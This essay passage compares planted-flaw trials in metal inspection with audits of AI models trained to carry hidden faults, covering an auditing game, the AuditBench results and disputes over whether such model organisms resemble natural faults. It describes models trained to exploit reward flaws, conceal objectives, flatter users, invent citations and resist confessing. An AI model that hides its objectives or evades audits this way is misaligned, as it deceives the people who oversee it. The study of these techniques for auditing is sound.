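In a trial with planted flaws, engineers mix the flawed specimens with sound ones, and inspectors examine the lot without knowing which is which. If the instrument reports only a hit or a miss, the engineers fit an S-shaped curve to the results. If it gives a signal, they can get more from each specimen. They plot the signal against the size of the flaw and fit a straight line, sometimes after taking logarithms. They then work out how often a flaw of each size would produce a signal above the level at which inspectors act:

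$$\text{POD}(a)=\Phi\left(\frac{\beta_0+\beta_1 a-\hat a_{\text{dec}}}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here a is the flaw size, β₀ + β₁a is the average signal from flaws of that size, σ is the scatter around that average, and â_dec is the decision threshold. Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point.

Suppose the average signal is 50 millivolts per millimetre of crack depth, the scatter is 20 millivolts, and inspectors act on any signal above 100 millivolts.

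| Crack depth | Average signal | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 50 mV | 0.6% |
| 1.5 mm | 75 mV | 11% |
| 2 mm | 100 mV | 50% |
| 2.5 mm | 125 mV | 89% |
| 3 mm | 150 mV | 99.4% |

At 2 mm the average signal equals the threshold, so the inspection detects half of the cracks of that size. The standards organisation ASTM (2021) likewise describes the threshold as the signal that corresponds to the flaw size found 50% of the time. The inspection detects 90% of cracks at about 2.5 mm. Lowering the threshold to 75 millivolts would reduce that size to about 2 mm but cause more false alarms.

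A simpler trial tests one flaw size. NASA's standard method requires 29 specimens with flaws of that size. An inspector who has a 90% chance of finding each flaw has a 4.7% chance of finding all 29 (0.9²⁹), so a perfect score shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%. A trial that allows one miss needs 46 specimens to show the same.

Inspectors vary, as flaws do. Prosser (2023) describes a newer NASA requirement that a study behind a standard flaw size include at least ten inspectors who are representative of the rest. NASA then chooses a flaw size large enough that 90% of inspectors would pass at that size. NASA also recommends that no inspector wrongly reject more than 1% of sound material.

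Old detection figures need checking too. In a survey begun in 2022, NASA traced its standard flaw sizes back through about 50 years of documents. The trials of the 1970s had problems, including how engineers had made the flaws and analysed the data. As a result, some of the sizes were too optimistic by modern methods, and anyone who relied on them gave clean inspections too much weight.

### AI models with planted faults

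The AI counterpart is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a hidden fault, often called a model organism. In a 2025 auditing game, Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it and to conceal that objective. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model, and three found it. Four teams are too few to give a useful detection rate, and the same teams cannot repeat the game because they now know the answer.

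In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can start afresh every time. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, inventing citations, or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any was right.

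| Tools, in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI model writes many passages of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI model writes many openings with which the target must begin its reply | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Anthropic's Petri tool | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

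Some extra tools made the investigator worse. The adjustment for honesty often led models to report faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these. Petri's summaries helped with some faults and hurt with others. For models that defer to users, they raised the investigator's successes from 17 to 41 out of 64 attempts, but for models preoccupied with animal welfare, they lowered its score from 60 to 37.

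The investigator also missed faults that its tools had found. Petri's summaries of one model directly described the model's growing enthusiasm, but the investigator attributed it to flattery. The note "paint" on the fan-blade record was the same mistake. Such mistakes are a good reason to test the tool and its user together.

Success depended even more on how the researchers had planted the fault. They trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it, then trained all of them not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained with documents and the milder method, and 22.2% of the time on those trained with conversations and the stricter one. With the latter models, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer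 looking for a natural fault doesn't know which of these planted faults it resembles. EDF faced a similar uncertainty when it had to use a procedure approved for fatigue cracks to find stress corrosion.

AuditBench lacks two things that a metal trial would normally include. It has no fault-free models, and because an investigator that must make ten guesses will report ten faults even in a sound model, the success rates do not show how often a real audit would raise a false alarm. It also has no curve of detection rate against fault size. For a model, the closest measure of size may be how often the behaviour appears. If a fault shows up in 1% of replies, 100 varied questions have a 63% chance of revealing it at least once, and at 0.1% the chance is about 10%. Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often each model displayed its fault, but only in scenarios written to bring that fault out,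 which an auditor who doesn't yet know the fault would not have.

Trials with planted faults already inform real decisions. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report, METR lists the evidence it considered, which includes the results of trials with model organisms (models with deliberately planted faults) and information about similarity to earlier models.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

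Sheshadri and colleagues created the fault in each model with a narrow course of extra training, which earlier research had shown to leave a small and fairly readable mark on a model's internal activity. They doubt that such faults are representative in this respect, because a fault that emerged from the whole of a model's training might be spread more thinly and be harder to find.

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note, goes further by arguing that planting a fault can damage the rest of the model. The researchers tested several published sets of model organisms. Most had become less consistent in their preferences than the models they came from, and many worse at following instructions. The researchers also looked at a smaller version of the AuditBench models, trained on documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. Of 18,584 replies,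 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker, although nobody had told the models to play that part. In a sample of these replies, 41% were unrelated to the question, and about half of those also described the hidden fault as if it were documented fact.

Together, those figures imply that about 3% of all replies revealed the secret for no reason. An auditor who read 100 replies would have roughly a 96% chance of finding at least one that explicitly described the fault. Models with natural faults are unlikely to describe them like this, so a tool could score well on the test models by detecting leaked training text.

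Replies to the note dispute part of it. One of AuditBench's developers pointed out that the benchmark's main results did not use the smaller models, and that the team had trained those models without any written reasoning, which probably explains why their reasoning broke down. Another reader thought most of the evidence of damage was weak, because a model trained to be poetic should be expected to follow instructions less exactly, but agreed that faults that are too obvious are a problem for testing auditors. Independent researchers reported that a tool built to surface leaked text raised the average success rate on AuditBench to 73%, which supports the main worry even if the models are otherwise undamaged.

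Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the trial. A reader commenting on *Three types of model organism* distinguishes organisms built to be realistic from those built as a worst case, which need not be realistic. Auditors who reliably find a fault that is harder to detect than any natural one can probably find the natural ones too. AuditBench's hardest models were meant partly as worst cases, but the research on narrow training suggests that even they may be too easy.

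Metal inspection has the same problem in a milder form, because a notch cut by a machine is not a fatigue crack. But engineers can check their results against the metal itself. To test its improved ultrasonic method, EDF could cut out welds and examine them for defects. Nobody can list a model's faults this way, so the best substitute is a natural fault that has already been found. Anthropic replayed its three main incidents through a new set of monitors that read the models' written reasoning. The monitors caught two and missed the one involving Mythos 5. This tested them on real defects, but only three, all of a kind that people now know about.

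### Should AI developers borrow from aviation and nuclear power?

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues for borrowing nuclear energy's ways of governing organisations that could cause rare disasters, and aviation software's rigorous documentation and validation by outsiders. It also describes a school of thought that favours transferring the control structures of such industries to advanced AI with only minor adjustment. Koessler and Schuett, whom it cites, would instead combine tools from finance, nuclear energy and biological containment. The second approach is easier to defend because some practices transfer better than others. Keeping raw records is as useful for a model as for a weld, but an inspection interval based on crack growth has no obvious use for a model whose weights do not change.

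Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out most of the method. Two influential papers, by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, justify safety cases for AI partly by their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. If researchers leave out the techniques those industries rely on, the industries' record is no longer a reason to expect success. This criticism is sound and applies to any similarity argument. Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards before they build a model and manage them until they retire it. For instance, a developer might change the training data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, or consider whether a more capable design is worth having if its written reasoning becomes harder to follow.

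But this assumes developers can connect a decision in training with a hazard in use. Anthropic went back through its training data and models as far as the Claude 4 series and found no definitive cause of the biased reasoning in its incidents. Aircraft engineers can't always find a cause either, but they have a much better theory of how metal breaks than AI developers have of how training shapes a model's behavior. Feakins and colleagues show that AI developers should not claim the authority of older industries without doing the work those industries do, but they don't show that this work would give the same assurance for AI.

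Other critics distrust the safety case itself. Greenblatt argues that it has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that once evaluators have confirmed one compelling case, "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues answer that British military practice, which Bowen and colleagues cite, requires reassessment until a system is retired. They add that engineers call cases that rubber-stamp a decision "paper safety". They are right about what the rules intend, but Davis-Besse was subject to continuing inspection and detailed regulation, and FirstEnergy still got its delay with the help of a letter that overstated what its inspectors had seen. The history of nuclear power supports Greenblatt's worry as well as anything in AI does.

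Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most concern weapons, arms races and international agreements, and domestic safety regulation is only one of her four categories. She reports objections from Kaushik, Stewart, Sepasspour and others that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, depends heavily on private companies, and develops quickly in directions that experts disagree about. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. That seems right for inspections, where it is useful to know that more frequent testing made the fan blades safer but would not have helped Ariane.

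In a work included in her review, Stafford and colleagues (2022) modelled a technology race and found that investment in safety can increase risk by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Credit for past evaluations could have the same effect if developers use the time it saves only to release the next model earlier.

*Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) also raises doubts. It considers what would happen if nuclear plant operators wanted to use AI, and finds few attempts to write safety cases for AI in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The two examples it cites are narrow, hard to extend and based on hypothetical systems. It expects traditional safety cases to struggle to provide the certainty that nuclear uses demand. A nuclear regulator might therefore reject an AI developer's safety case even if the developer had used the nuclear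 industry's methods.
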